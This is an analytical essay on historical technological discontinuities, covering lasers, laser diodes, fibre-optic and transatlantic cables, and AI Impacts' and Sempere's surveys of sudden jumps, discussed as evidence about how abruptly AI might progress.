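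Measurement improved more abruptly. Apollo 11's astronauts left reflectors on the Moon in 1969, and a laser pulse takes about 2.5 seconds to travel there and back. If astronomers time the return to within a nanosecond, they know the distance to within 15 centimetres. Three years later, physicists at the US National Bureau of Standards used a laser to measure the speed of light to within about 1.1 metres per second. The best measurement in 1958 had an uncertainty of 100 metres per second, and the best in 1926 had one of 4,000. The uncertainty had therefore been shrinking by about 11.5 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, so the 91-fold gain of 1972 arrived about 25 years early:

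$$\frac{\ln 91}{0.115} - 14 \approx 25$$

By AI Impacts' standard that is a moderate jump, though a trend based on only two measurements is a rough guide. In 1983 international authorities fixed the value of the speed of light and redefined the metre as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second. These gains came directly from the purity and narrowness of laser light and required few changes outside the laboratory.

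The laser was ready years before the other things shops needed to scan products, including cheap computers and a common code on packages. Norman Woodland and Bernard Silver patented a barcode in 1952, but their reader used a 500-watt bulb and there was no cheap computer to look up prices. American grocers agreed on a common code in 1973, and a supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first product in June 1974. Scanners then spread slowly, because they saved little time until most packages carried the code, and food companies had little reason to print it until many shops had scanners.

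Compact discs became practical only after laser diodes improved. Four American organisations made laser diodes in 1962, but these worked efficiently only at −196 °C. Soviet researchers and then Bell Labs got diodes to run continuously at room temperature around 1970, but the early ones failed within seconds or minutes. According to Shimizu and Wakutsu's *Entrepreneurial Spin-Outs and Vanishing Technological Trajectory*, Sony and Philips released the compact disc in 1982 with a diode that emitted light at 780 nanometres. By 1985, Japanese companies had also developed diodes that competed with helium-neon lasers in barcode readers.

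A laser with a shorter wavelength makes a smaller spot, so a disc can hold more data. The DVD, which arrived in Japan in 1996, used a 650-nanometre laser and held about seven times as much per layer as a compact disc. Most of that gain came from parts of the system other than the laser. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.44 and a stronger lens for about 1.8, while the remaining factor of 2.8 came mostly from tighter engineering margins and more efficient coding.

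Extreme ultraviolet chip-making took the longest. A carbon dioxide laser, a type invented at Bell Labs in 1964, hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second and turns them into a hot gas that emits light at 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine needs a vacuum and very precise mirrors instead of lenses. Carbon dioxide lasers had been cutting steel for half a century by the time chipmakers used them this way. The delay had more to do with developing the mirrors, the light source and the rest of the machine than with inventing the laser.

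### The trend in light intensity

AI Impacts also tracked the highest light intensity reached by artificial sources or focused sunlight. Focused sunlight and burning magnesium held most of the records until the mercury arc lamps of the 1930s, and the record intensity grew by an average of about 0.4 percent a year from 424 BC to 1943. That growth estimate is on the high side because it assumes that ancient burning glasses were only just strong enough to start a fire.

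The one large jump in the brightness of artificial light came from explosives. During the Manhattan Project, scientists needed very brief, bright flashes to photograph test implosions. They surrounded high explosive with argon gas, which the shock wave heated to about 25,000 kelvin. Earlier lamps and explosives had reached only 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin. AI Impacts dates the first argon flash to 1943 and estimates that it was roughly 1,000 years ahead of the previous trend.

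Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, judged that this jump was not robust. The earlier record has few points, and AI Impacts did not thoroughly investigate how arc lamps improved between 1808 and 1936. If they had not improved at all, the 1936 lamp would also have been a large jump. But AI Impacts argues that its generous estimate of early progress makes the 1943 jump look smaller than it was. The size of the jump is therefore very uncertain, but the later change in growth rate is far too large to be an artefact of the early data.

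Grace puts average growth in light intensity over the following 65 years at 90 percent a year, mostly through increasingly intense lasers. AI Impacts' page on light intensity gives 190 percent, but that rate would multiply intensity by about $10^{30}$ in 65 years. The same page lists the best lasers as $10^{16}$ times as intense as an argon flash, which implies about 76 percent a year. Grace's figure is much closer to that, and the 190 percent may be a yearly multiplier of 1.9 that somebody misread as a growth rate.

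The first laser did not amount to even a ten-year jump on this measure when AI Impacts compared it with the faster trend that started from the 1936 lamp and included the argon flash. A tenfold gain equals about 577 years of progress at the old rate of 0.4 percent a year, but only 3.6 years at the new rate of 90 percent. The laser was part of a long acceleration, and some of its gains would have counted as enormous jumps against the old rate.

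### Chirped pulse amplification

Squeezing a laser pulse's energy into a shorter time raises its intensity, but a sufficiently intense pulse damages the amplifier. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou, physicists at the University of Rochester, avoided this damage with a method called *chirped pulse amplification*. They stretched a short pulse so that its different wavelengths arrived at different times, amplified the long, weak pulse, and then compressed it again.

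For example, a one-joule pulse that lasts 100 femtoseconds (a tenth of a trillionth of a second) has a power of about 10 terawatts. If the laser first stretches the pulse to a nanosecond, the amplifier has to withstand only about one gigawatt, 10,000 times less. Physicists credit this method with raising peak intensity by several orders of magnitude, and Strickland and Mourou shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

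The contribution of chirped pulse amplification is hard to judge from AI Impacts' summary figures. AI Impacts reports that maximum intensity doubled every four months in the first 15 years after the laser and about once a year over roughly five decades. Taken literally, the first rate gives 45 doublings by 1975 and the second gives about 50 in total, which leaves only five for the next 35 years. But if the early doubling time was five months, 14 doublings remain, a gain of about 16,000-fold. Small rounding errors can therefore make chirped pulse amplification look either minor or very important.

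Intensity is also a poor guide to most uses of lasers. A checkout scanner needs about a milliwatt, and shopkeepers gained nothing from a laser powerful enough to tear atoms apart. Very short pulses did help eye surgeons, who began using them in the early 2000s to cut a thin flap in the cornea before reshaping the cornea. AI Impacts notes that neither the Manhattan Project's scientists nor the laser's inventors were trying to maximise intensity. A measure that few people want to improve can change suddenly without much effect on everyday technology.

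### Laser diodes in the United States and Japan

American researchers led the early work on laser diodes, but Japanese companies came to dominate the mass markets. Hiroshi Shimizu and Naohiko Wakutsu, researchers at Japanese universities, attribute much of this shift to scientists changing jobs. In the 1960s and 1970s, companies in both countries worked on the same problems, chiefly how to make diodes last longer and emit the right wavelengths. From the late 1970s, many American scientists left large companies such as RCA and Bell Labs to found or join start-ups.

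In *Spin-Outs and Patterns of Subsequent Innovation*, a later version of their study, Shimizu and Wakutsu used patents to trace the careers of the most cited 1 percent of diode inventors. About 74 percent of those in the United States had changed employer at least once, compared with 17 percent in Japan. They counted 41 moves from established firms to start-ups in the United States but only one in Japan.

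The start-ups mostly served small markets that their founders' former employers did not want, such as sensors, short-distance communications and pumps for other lasers. Greg Olsen, who left RCA in 1984 to make light detectors, recalled that RCA considered a market of one or two million dollars unimportant, but to him it "didn't seem small at all". Large Japanese manufacturers needed high sales to pay for their factories, so they kept improving diodes for discs, printers and long-distance communications.

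Shimizu and Wakutsu argue that this scattering slowed American progress on the basic technology. Specialists take years to train, so a company cannot quickly replace the ones who leave. Improvements also build on one another, so an early departure does more harm than a late one. American organisations had more patents in total on basic diode technology until 1984, and Japanese organisations had more from 1985. The Japanese companies kept working on the technology, but their profits fell because they competed for the same markets.

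The decline of American electronics companies is a serious rival explanation for the change. Their share of the world market fell from 71 percent in 1960 to 27 percent in 1986, and a company that no longer makes disc players has little reason to improve the diodes inside them. The earlier version of the study calls this decline the first catalyst for the change. The later version plays it down, because several scientists left RCA before General Electric bought it in 1986 and while RCA was still investing in diodes. That timing doesn't rule out the explanation, since market share had been falling for years and engineers may have foreseen the consequences.

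Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of progress, because they show who was working on basic diodes but not whether diodes improved more slowly than they otherwise would have. An expert panel that Shimizu quotes in his doctoral thesis found that Japan clearly led in consumer products but that both countries were competitive in communications, one of the two main markets that start-ups had supposedly drawn American scientists away from. Diodes kept improving and their wavelengths kept getting shorter, with Japanese companies doing much of the work. The scattering of American scientists may have ended the United States' lead without delaying the technology for the rest of the world. Shimizu and Wakutsu warn against generalising from one industry in two countries.

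The most plausible lesson is that new uses and basic improvements compete for the same skilled people while a technology is young. Engineers can leave to start companies too soon. RCA engineers founded Laser Diode Laboratories in 1967, but its diodes were unreliable and short-lived, and it could not build a successful industrial business. Start-ups did better once diodes had matured.

Products developed for small markets could also matter to many others. In 1983, scientists from Xerox founded SDL, one of the first important suppliers of high-power diodes. Around 1988, diodes became a practical way to supply energy to *solid-state* lasers, which use crystals, in place of lamps up to 20 times larger. This made the lasers efficient enough that designers could accept losing some energy in special crystals that halve the wavelength of light. One family of lasers could now produce many of the wavelengths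 that had required different gases or dyes.

After that, different kinds of laser began to compete with one another. Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper argue that the market for diode-pumped lasers grew large enough to justify expensive research into cutting costs, which small producers could not match. The number of American laser producers fell from 172 in 1996 to 87 in 2007. Germany had the same technology but no comparable fall, which Buenstorf and Heinisch attribute partly to stronger university start-ups. Diode pumping gave many kinds of laser users a shared component, but it arrived nearly three decades after Maiman's laser, and solid-state laser prices then fell gradually as the pumps improved.

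## The laser and optical fibre in long-distance communication

The laser's inventors expected it to carry messages. According to Li's *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical*, Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow titled the first laser patent "Maser and maser communication systems", after the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor. A signal that occupies a wider band of frequencies can carry more information. Infrared light oscillates about 200 trillion times a second, tens of thousands of times faster than the microwaves that carried telephone calls, so even a narrow band around a laser's frequency has room for an enormous number of calls. Yet telephone companies did not begin installing commercial systems that used laser light until 1980, twenty years after the first laser.

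### Glass, diodes and repeaters

A laser beam in open air spreads out, and bad weather can block it. A glass fibre avoids both problems because light that meets the edge of its core at a shallow angle reflects back inside. Doctors were using short fibres to look into the stomach in the 1960s, but the glass absorbed too much light for longer distances. The fibres of the time lost over 1,000 decibels (dB) per kilometre. Every 10 dB cuts the light to a tenth, so less than a tenth was left after ten metres.

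In 1966 Charles Kao and George Hockham showed that impurities caused most of the light loss in glass fibre and that pure glass could lose less than 5 dB per kilometre. Corning, an American glassmaker, made the first usable fibre four years later. By 1979 a Japanese group had made fibre with losses close to the physical limit set by light scattering in the glass itself.

| Year | Loss per km | Light left after 1 km | Distance at which a thousandth is left |
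|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | over 1,000 dB | effectively none | under 30 m |
| 1970 | 20 dB | 1% | 1.5 km |
| 1972 | 4 dB | 40% | 7.5 km |
| 1979 | 0.2 dB | 95% | 150 km |

The last column shows roughly how far apart the *repeaters*, devices that detect a weakened signal and send out a fresh copy, could be. The best copper telephone cables were *coaxial*, with one conductor inside another. The fastest needed a repeater about every kilometre, which made them expensive to install and maintain.

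Telephone companies also needed a tiny laser that they could switch on and off millions of times a second. Laser diodes could do this once they ran continuously at room temperature, which they first did in 1970, the same year as Corning's fibre. Engineers then spent much of the 1970s making them last.

AT&T sent test signals through fibres in Chicago on 1 April 1977. Three weeks later General Telephone and Electronics carried live calls over fibre in Long Beach, California, and the British Post Office soon followed. Commercial systems in 1980 sent 45 megabits (million bits) per second, enough for nearly 700 calls on one fibre, with repeaters up to 10 kilometres apart. Engineers then moved to a longer wavelength, 1.3 micrometres, at which glass loses less light. This required lasers and detectors made from a different semiconductor, and fibres with narrower cores that smeared the pulses less.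 By 1987 commercial systems sent 1,700 megabits per second with repeaters about 50 kilometres apart.

### Across the Atlantic

The first transatlantic fibre cable, TAT-8, opened in 1988. According to a decision by the American communications regulator (FCC, 1984), the owners planned two working pairs of fibres and a spare. They turned down an AT&T proposal that was 7.2 percent cheaper, partly because some countries wanted work for their own manufacturers. Designing, building and laying the cable took seven years and cost $361 million, according to a news report in TELECOM Digest.

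Each working pair carried 280 megabits per second, about a sixth of what the best land systems managed by 1987. The cable's owners had reason to be cautious, because repairing a laser on the seabed is slow and expensive, and Tech Monitor reported that the cable was supposed to last 25 years. Traffic filled the cable in eighteen months, though the owners had expected spare capacity for a decade.

TAT-8's repeaters turned light into electricity and back. Each could handle only one wavelength per fibre, so adding a wavelength would have meant adding a full set of repeaters. In 1987 groups led by David Payne and Emmanuel Desurvire published a better method, an amplifier made from fibre containing traces of erbium. A semiconductor laser energises the erbium, which then strengthens passing light several hundredfold without converting it to electricity. The amplifier works over a wide enough band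 to strengthen dozens of wavelengths at once.

Amplifiers made it practical to send a separate stream of data on each of many wavelengths, a technique called *wavelength-division multiplexing*. Broadcasters had long done the same with radio frequencies, but engineers had to develop new devices to combine and separate the wavelengths of light. From about 1992 the capacity of the best systems doubled roughly every eight months. In 1996 three research groups reported sending more than a terabit (a trillion bits) per second through one fibre, 400 times the best rate six years earlier.

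In the 1980s engineers tried *coherent* receivers, which detect the phase of the light as well as its brightness, but these were complicated, and the new amplifiers made them unnecessary. Designers returned to them after 2000, when chips had become cheap and fast enough to do the difficult parts, including correcting distortion from the fibre.

### Three measures without a jump

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked for sudden gains in three series and found none equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The series cover all technologies from the telegraph to modern fibre (1840–2015), fibre alone (1975–2000), and the total capacity of transatlantic cables (1956–2018). According to a 2023 note, the page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect the conclusion.

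The first two series use *bandwidth times distance*, the number of bits per second multiplied by the distance between repeaters. Engineers combine the two because they can often send data faster over a shorter distance. For all technologies together, whether fibre was a jump depends on the assumed trend. If the record consists of two exponentials, with faster growth after the change to fibre, then fibre was a jump of 27 years. If growth was itself speeding up exponentially, there was no jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts prefers the accelerating curve because it fits better.

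One objection to that choice is that the researchers picked the curve after seeing the whole record, including fibre. An engineer in 1975 who expected the recent growth of about 11 percent a year to continue would have underestimated the growth that followed. The tests by Nagy and colleagues don't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or abruptly, because both patterns fitted their two bandwidth series about equally well.

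A direct comparison of the old and new systems is more convincing. The most advanced coaxial system, from 1975, carried 274 megabits per second with repeaters about one kilometre apart. The first commercial fibre systems carried 45 megabits over ten kilometres:

$$\frac{45 \times 10}{274 \times 1} \approx 1.6$$

AI Impacts puts the gain from fibre at no more than a factor of two, or about six years of progress at the old rate. To be 27 years ahead of an 11 percent trend, fibre would have had to be about 17 times better than expected. The 27-year estimate probably arises because the data include only the main types of system and leave out later improvements to coaxial cable. The best coaxial system was six times faster than the first fibre systems, although Li writes that fibre's data rates were "orders of magnitude larger" than those of the cables then in use. Fibre's advantage was that it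 needed a tenth as many repeaters.

The first fibre products were only modestly better than copper, but fibre greatly sped up progress in long-distance communication. Bandwidth times distance in commercial fibre systems rose about 190-fold between 1980 and 1987, slightly more than doubling every year. Laboratory records also doubled about once a year between 1975 and 2000.

The yearly doubling also explains why the series for fibre alone has no jump. A ten-year jump would have required a thousandfold gain in one step. Even the 400-fold rise in capacity between 1990 and 1996 would have put fibre less than three years ahead of a trend that doubled every year.

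A new physical principle can cause a much larger jump than fibre did. Before 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took more than a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable could send a short one within hours. AI Impacts counts that as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, because ships had been getting faster only slowly. Fibre began with only a small advantage over cables that were still improving.

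### One route at a time

Totals across many cables, or averages over 150 years, could hide jumps that users of a single route would have noticed. Grace considers a similar possibility, that narrow trends are jumpier than broad ones, but also points out that some jumps happen when a steadily improving technology overtakes the leader in a broader category. Steady improvement can also produce a jump when a technology has to pass a threshold before it can be used. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly that far. Fibre likewise improved on land for a decade before it crossed an ocean, so TAT-8 is a good place to look for a jump.

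The Los Angeles Times' *New Transatlantic Cable Ready* reported that TAT-8, the new fibre-optic cable, could carry 40,000 calls, compared with 8,500 on TAT-7, the copper cable of 1983. The IEEE's *Trans-Atlantic Telephone Fiber-optic Submarine Cable (TAT-8)* gives a tenfold increase, which matches the 4,000 circuits that TAT-7 had when it opened. But the FCC's *Trans-Ocean Fiber Optic Cable Capacity* lists TAT-8 at only 7,560 standard digital circuits. The figure of 40,000 must therefore depend on equipment that fits about five calls into each circuit, for example by filling the pauses in one conversation with speech from another. Operators had filled pauses this way on copper cables since 1960.

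The largest Atlantic cable had 36 circuits in 1956 and 4,000 in 1976, a growth rate of about 27 percent a year. At that rate, each comparison can be converted into years of growth. The last column gives those years minus the five between TAT-7 and TAT-8, which is TAT-8's lead over the trend.

| Comparison | TAT-7 | TAT-8 | Gain | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits on both cables | 4,000 | 7,560 | 1.9 times | −2.3 |
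| Calls on both cables | 8,500 | 40,000 | 4.7 times | 1.6 |
| Circuits on TAT-7, calls on TAT-8 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 10 times | 4.8 |

Only the first two rows are like-for-like comparisons, and neither shows a large jump. TAT-7 had no more capacity than the 1976 cable, so growth had already stalled. With those flat years included, the trend was about 19 percent growth a year, and even the unfair comparison in the last row puts TAT-8 only about eight years ahead of it.

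The cost per voice channel between New York and London was about $23,000 on TAT-7 (copper), $8,900 on TAT-8 (fibre) and a predicted $4,500 on TAT-8's successor of 1992. The cost fell by about 17 percent a year between TAT-7 and TAT-8 and 16 percent a year between TAT-8 and its successor, so the change from copper to fibre lowered it at about the same rate as the change between two generations of fibre.

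The objection is stronger for the Pacific, where a fibre cable opened four months after TAT-8. The Los Angeles Times article *1st Transpacific Fiber-Optic Cable Links U.S., Japan* reported that it could carry 40,000 calls at once, while the two existing copper cables together could carry fewer than 1,000. At the Atlantic's growth rate, a 40-fold gain would take about 16 years, so the new cable would have been a moderate jump unless the previous one was at least six years old. The old Pacific cables together could carry only about as much as a single Atlantic cable of 1970, which suggests that much of the gain was overdue. The change callers noticed would also have been smaller than the increase in cable capacity, because satellites already carried calls across both oceans.

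Transatlantic cable capacity grew fastest later. TAT-11, which opened in 1993, carried about 1.1 gigabits (billion bits) per second, and TAT-14 was designed for 3.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second in 2001. That 2,800-fold gain in eight years equals about 34 years of progress at the coaxial rate. Measuring one step at a time misses most of this growth because several large cables opened in between. Each had roughly four to six times the capacity of the last, so no single one was as much as ten years ahead.

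AI Impacts notes faster growth from 1996 to 2001, followed by about 15 years of stagnation, and suspects the cause was heavy investment during the dot-com boom. Over six decades the fast and slow periods largely cancel out, so the long trend looks smooth. Anyone who bought capacity across the Atlantic in the late 1990s would have seen a dramatic change, although much of it was theoretical, because the figures are design capacities. When the boom ended in 2000, manufacturers were offering systems that could carry a terabit per second, but telephone companies had stopped buying.

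## Whether recorded technological jumps share an enabling invention

Studying famous inventions one by one could miss an obscure one that advanced several fields at once. Collecting known technological jumps and checking whether any share a cause could reveal such an invention. The largest such collection is one that researchers at AI Impacts began assembling in 2015 to judge whether AI might improve abruptly.

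### Ten clear jumps of a century or more

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of inventions or trends that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. For each suggestion it pursued, it looked for data on a closely related measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day for the cotton gin. It examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, from 63 events.

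Most of the 88 are unremarkable because the earlier data are too sparse or uneven to give a definite trend. Only twenty were clear, or "robust", and 14 of the twenty were worth at least a century of earlier progress. Ten events produced those 14 jumps:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Trends with a clear jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | 3 |
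| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 2 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 1 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 1 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | 2 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | 132 | 1 |
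| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 | 1 |
| R-7 missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 | 1 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | 1 |

The causes Grace suggests for the jumps have little in common. Nuclear weapons used a newly discovered source of energy, and the project to build them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The George Washington Bridge could have a far thinner deck than usual because of a new theory of how stiff long decks must be. The Germans apparently built the Paris Gun, which shelled the city from 75 miles away, to frighten Parisians, and accepted poor accuracy and small shells in return for range. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be a good ship. Grace would not be surprised if corrections changed the list of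 jumps by an event or two.

### Whether the events cluster

The last column of the table shows why ten events account for 14 jumps. The pyramid counts three times because the project tracked three versions of the height record, which were identical in 2650 BC. The *Great Eastern* counts twice, for cargo capacity and for weight of water displaced, and the 1919 flight twice, for passengers and for military loads. AI Impacts meant to avoid measures that closely resembled ones already known to contain jumps, but it included these. No event produced a clear century-scale jump in two unrelated fields.

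The same is true of all 63 events, including the small and doubtful ones. Eighteen of them caused jumps in more than one trend, and in every case the trends were versions of a single measure, either the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the height of structures or the size of ships. These three groups account for 62 of the 88 jumps, so the collection contains far fewer than 88 independent cases.

Some of the jumps are very narrow. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

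If the events had a common cause, their dates might also cluster. Nine of the ten events fell between 1858 and 1987. The *Great Eastern* and the first cable came within a year of each other, as did the Paris Gun and the Atlantic flight. If the nine events were scattered at random over those 130 years, each of the 36 possible pairs would have about a 2.3 percent chance of falling in the same or neighbouring years. We would then expect 0.8 such pairs on average, and two or more about one time in five. The dates therefore give little reason to suspect a common cause.

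The *Great Eastern* laid the second cable, which is the one direct link between two items on the list. Grace doubts that the project strictly needed such a large ship, since other ships had laid the first cable, though the second was about twice as heavy. She attributes most of the eight-year wait between the cables to a lack of support for the project.

The closest thing to a cluster comes from the Second World War. Between 1942 and 1945 the project records jumps in altitude (the German V-2 rocket), light intensity (the argon flash), speed across the Atlantic (the Lockheed Constellation aircraft) and explosives. Only the jump in explosives was clear, but the Manhattan Project was behind two of the four. The German missile programme cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, according to Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*. These advances shared a sudden, large increase in military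 spending. Such a surge can therefore advance several fields within a few years even without a single enabling invention, and that seems the more relevant precedent for AI if governments ever race to build it.

The absence of a shared invention is still weak evidence, because AI Impacts did not design the project to look for one. It usually measured an invention's effect in one area. Penicillin treats many infections, but the project examined only syphilis, where it found no jump of ten years in either cases or deaths. Several inventions that spread widely could have affected only a few of the 21 areas. Chess programs, image recognition and telecommunications relied on chips, at least in recent decades, and none of them jumped by ten years. The best chess programs improved so evenly that a 2008 result only four years ahead of trend stands out on the graph. The lack of jumps in these areas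 fits the smooth trends in chips themselves, but three areas are too few to rule out shared jumps elsewhere.

### Range and the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Two of them, the first non-stop flight and the missile, were jumps because years of gains in speed could not affect the record until a vehicle had the range to cross the ocean.

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. By 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew the ocean in a modified bomber, aeroplanes were four times as fast as the best liners. Aeroplane speed had grown by roughly 9 percent a year since the Wright brothers,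 while liner speed had grown by little more than 1 percent. The flight was a jump for both passengers and military loads because they had to travel in the same vehicle. It was not a jump for short messages, which had been crossing by telegraph for half a century.

Missiles faced a stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Over flat ground without air resistance, the most efficient launch angle is 45 degrees, and a missile that lands at distance $R$ has an average speed over the ground of

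$$\sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The shortest crossing is about 1,600 miles, which gives about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft to have crossed by 1945 had averaged 288 knots. Any missile that could reach the other side would therefore have beaten the aircraft record about 24 times over. Grace points out that anyone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have predicted the jump.

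In 1944 a V-2 rocket climbed to 174.6 kilometres, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020). To coast that high, it must have been travelling at roughly 3,000 knots when its engine cut out, ten times the speed of the best transatlantic aircraft of 1945. But its range was far too short to cross the Atlantic, so it did not affect the transatlantic speed record. Someone who watched only that record would have seen slow progress and no warning of the jump in 1957.

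The size of that shock depends heavily on the assumed trend. The figure of about 500 years, in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, treats earlier progress as a straight line. But the record had risen from 138 knots in 1937 to 288 in 1945, which is also consistent with growth of about 9 percent a year. On that assumption, the missile's speed of about 10,000 knots was much less far ahead:

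$$\frac{\ln(10{,}000/288)}{\ln(288/138)/8.2} - 12 \approx 28$$

That would make the R-7 a moderate jump and reduce the list of century-scale events to nine. Eight years of data are too few to show which curve is right. The 1919 flight is a century-scale jump on either curve, though on an exponential trend it was about 100 years ahead instead of 351.

### Rockets and jets

Rockets come closest to being a shared cause of clear jumps in two areas. In the same year as the R-7, a rocket launched pellets that kept moving away from the Earth and were 864,000 kilometres up after one day. AI Impacts counts this as 35 years of progress in altitude and judges it a clear departure from the trend. The V-2 had already put altitude 120 years ahead of the trend in 1942, but that jump was not clear because the Paris Gun had disrupted the record shortly before.

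Altitude and missile speed are hardly separate fields, however. A rocket that goes fast enough can go both high and far, so one improvement shows up in both records. Even so, the V-2 reached record altitudes 15 years before a rocket could carry a weapon across the Atlantic. According to Grace, the pellets were also surprising only against a trend that mixed rockets with guns and balloons, not against the trend for liquid-fuel rockets alone.

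Jet engines had smaller effects, spread over about two decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds one jump more than ten years ahead of trend between 1903 and 1976. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour, a jump of 19 years. The jet engine alone can't explain this, because no propeller aircraft could reach even the previous record of 822 miles per hour. Jets must already have taken the record from propellers, without a jump of more than ten years.

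Jet cars transformed the land speed record in the 1960s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* treats the record both as one straight line and as several trends. Measured against the several trends, two early jet cars were 12 and 13 years ahead, though neither was the first of its kind. In 1974 Concorde and the SR-71, an American spy plane, each beat the record for carrying people across the Atlantic by about 20 years of progress. Neither jump was clear, because there were few earlier crossings to compare them with. These are all vehicle speed records, and none of the jumps reached 25 years, so the jet engine gives little support to the idea that one invention causes large jumps in unrelated fields at the same time.

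### When a bend looks like a jump

Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. So 14 of the 20 trends with a jump also had a sharp change in rate at the same time, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump. If the relationship is real, a sudden gain is a warning of faster progress to come. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

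Part of the relationship may come from the way the project measures jumps. Suppose that progress speeds up tenfold and the next record comes two years later. The new record contains 20 years of progress at the old rate, so it registers as an 18-year jump, even though nothing improved suddenly. More generally, if progress becomes $k$ times as fast and the next measurement comes after $d$ years, the apparent jump is

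$$(k-1)\,d \text{ years}$$

The land speed record is an extreme example. It grew about 90 times as fast once jet cars arrived, so about 40 days at the new rate equalled ten years of progress at the old one. Almost any record set after such a bend would look like a jump compared with the old trend. By contrast, YBa2Cu3O7 raised the highest superconducting temperature by 58 degrees in about a year, an increase that would have taken ten years even at the faster rate that followed.

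A bend may leave people time to notice the faster rate and respond, whereas after a genuine jump the new ability is already there. A sparse record can make the two look identical, which matters for AI if researchers test systems only occasionally.

### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it suspected them, so the 32 percent of its trends that had a clear century-scale jump is at best an upper limit. Sempere wanted a fairer sample, so he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judged each mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity at some point, 13 may have had one and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big: those in aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the copying of DNA.

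His list is a slightly better place to look for shared inventions because it contains several users of the same component. Hearing aids and telephones both used the transistor, but he judged that there was probably no discontinuity in either. For television he answered maybe and cited a better camera tube. Radio is the only one where he credits the transistor with a big change, and the high price of the first transistor radio counts against that claim. By his ratings, the transistor did not produce jumps in several fields at once. He does describe automation as a field that "generates discontinuities in other fields", but he gives no dates or examples.

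Industrialisation is the most frequent shared cause in the database. Sempere mentions it, with varying confidence, for glass, railways, water supply, candles, furniture, paper and clocks. That fits the exception Robin Hanson makes for the industrial revolution, but the changes were decades apart. A machine made candles a cheap mass product in 1834, the push for better sanitation began around the 1850s, and a bottle-making machine cut the cost of 144 bottles from $1.80 to about 11 cents in 1905. Sempere rated none of the seven as big.

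He estimated that about a third of his 12 big cases would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or about one technology in twelve. In the 11 cases where he calculated a delay, the big change came 13 to 163 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. The average was 88 years. With delays this varied, a cluster of jumps soon after one invention would be unusual.

A researcher from the AI Impacts project replied that the two percentages measure different things. The project's 32 percent is the share of promising candidates that turned out to have a clear, large jump, while Sempere's 24 percent is the share of ordinary technologies that looked like candidates. Of the eight technologies that both had studied, Sempere had rated seven as plausible big jumps, and the project had found clear, large jumps in three. The researcher also noted that "robotics" covers many technologies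 and "condoms" very few, so a broad field can easily contain a jump somewhere while most of its parts improve smoothly. Sempere then found big jumps in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow fields, though medium ones were more common in the broad fields.

Rohin Shah accepted 24 percent as a reasonable figure for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he thought it too high for a jump in AI specifically around the time it reaches roughly human-level intelligence. He also disputed several entries, arguing, for example, that using much more petroleum is not the same as getting much better at heating homes. He gave more weight to printing, because the new method improved something people already wanted but very few had been trying to improve. Shah argued that heavy effort makes jumps less likely, since people find the easy improvements early.

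AI Impacts' figures give Shah some support. It separated measures of performance, which approximate the purpose of an activity, such as cotton ginned per person, from measures of features, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen trends in product features contained 73 jumps. Six trends in product performance contained only two, and neither equalled a century of progress at the previous rate. Repeated measures of ships and buildings inflate the first figure, but the other eight feature trends still had 27 jumps. The evidence on performance is thin, but it suggests that jumps are less common where people work directly on improving the thing measured, as AI developers do.

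The two surveys also disagree about whether the fall in book prices after Gutenberg was a jump. Sempere thinks it was and objects that AI Impacts did not count it as a clear one. Grace replies, in effect, that prices had probably fallen about as sharply when paper replaced parchment, so the later fall was not unusual, and that the data are poor. AI Impacts does find a change in trend, with the doubling time of book production falling from 104 years to 43 after the printing press. The records are too sparse to settle the disagreement.

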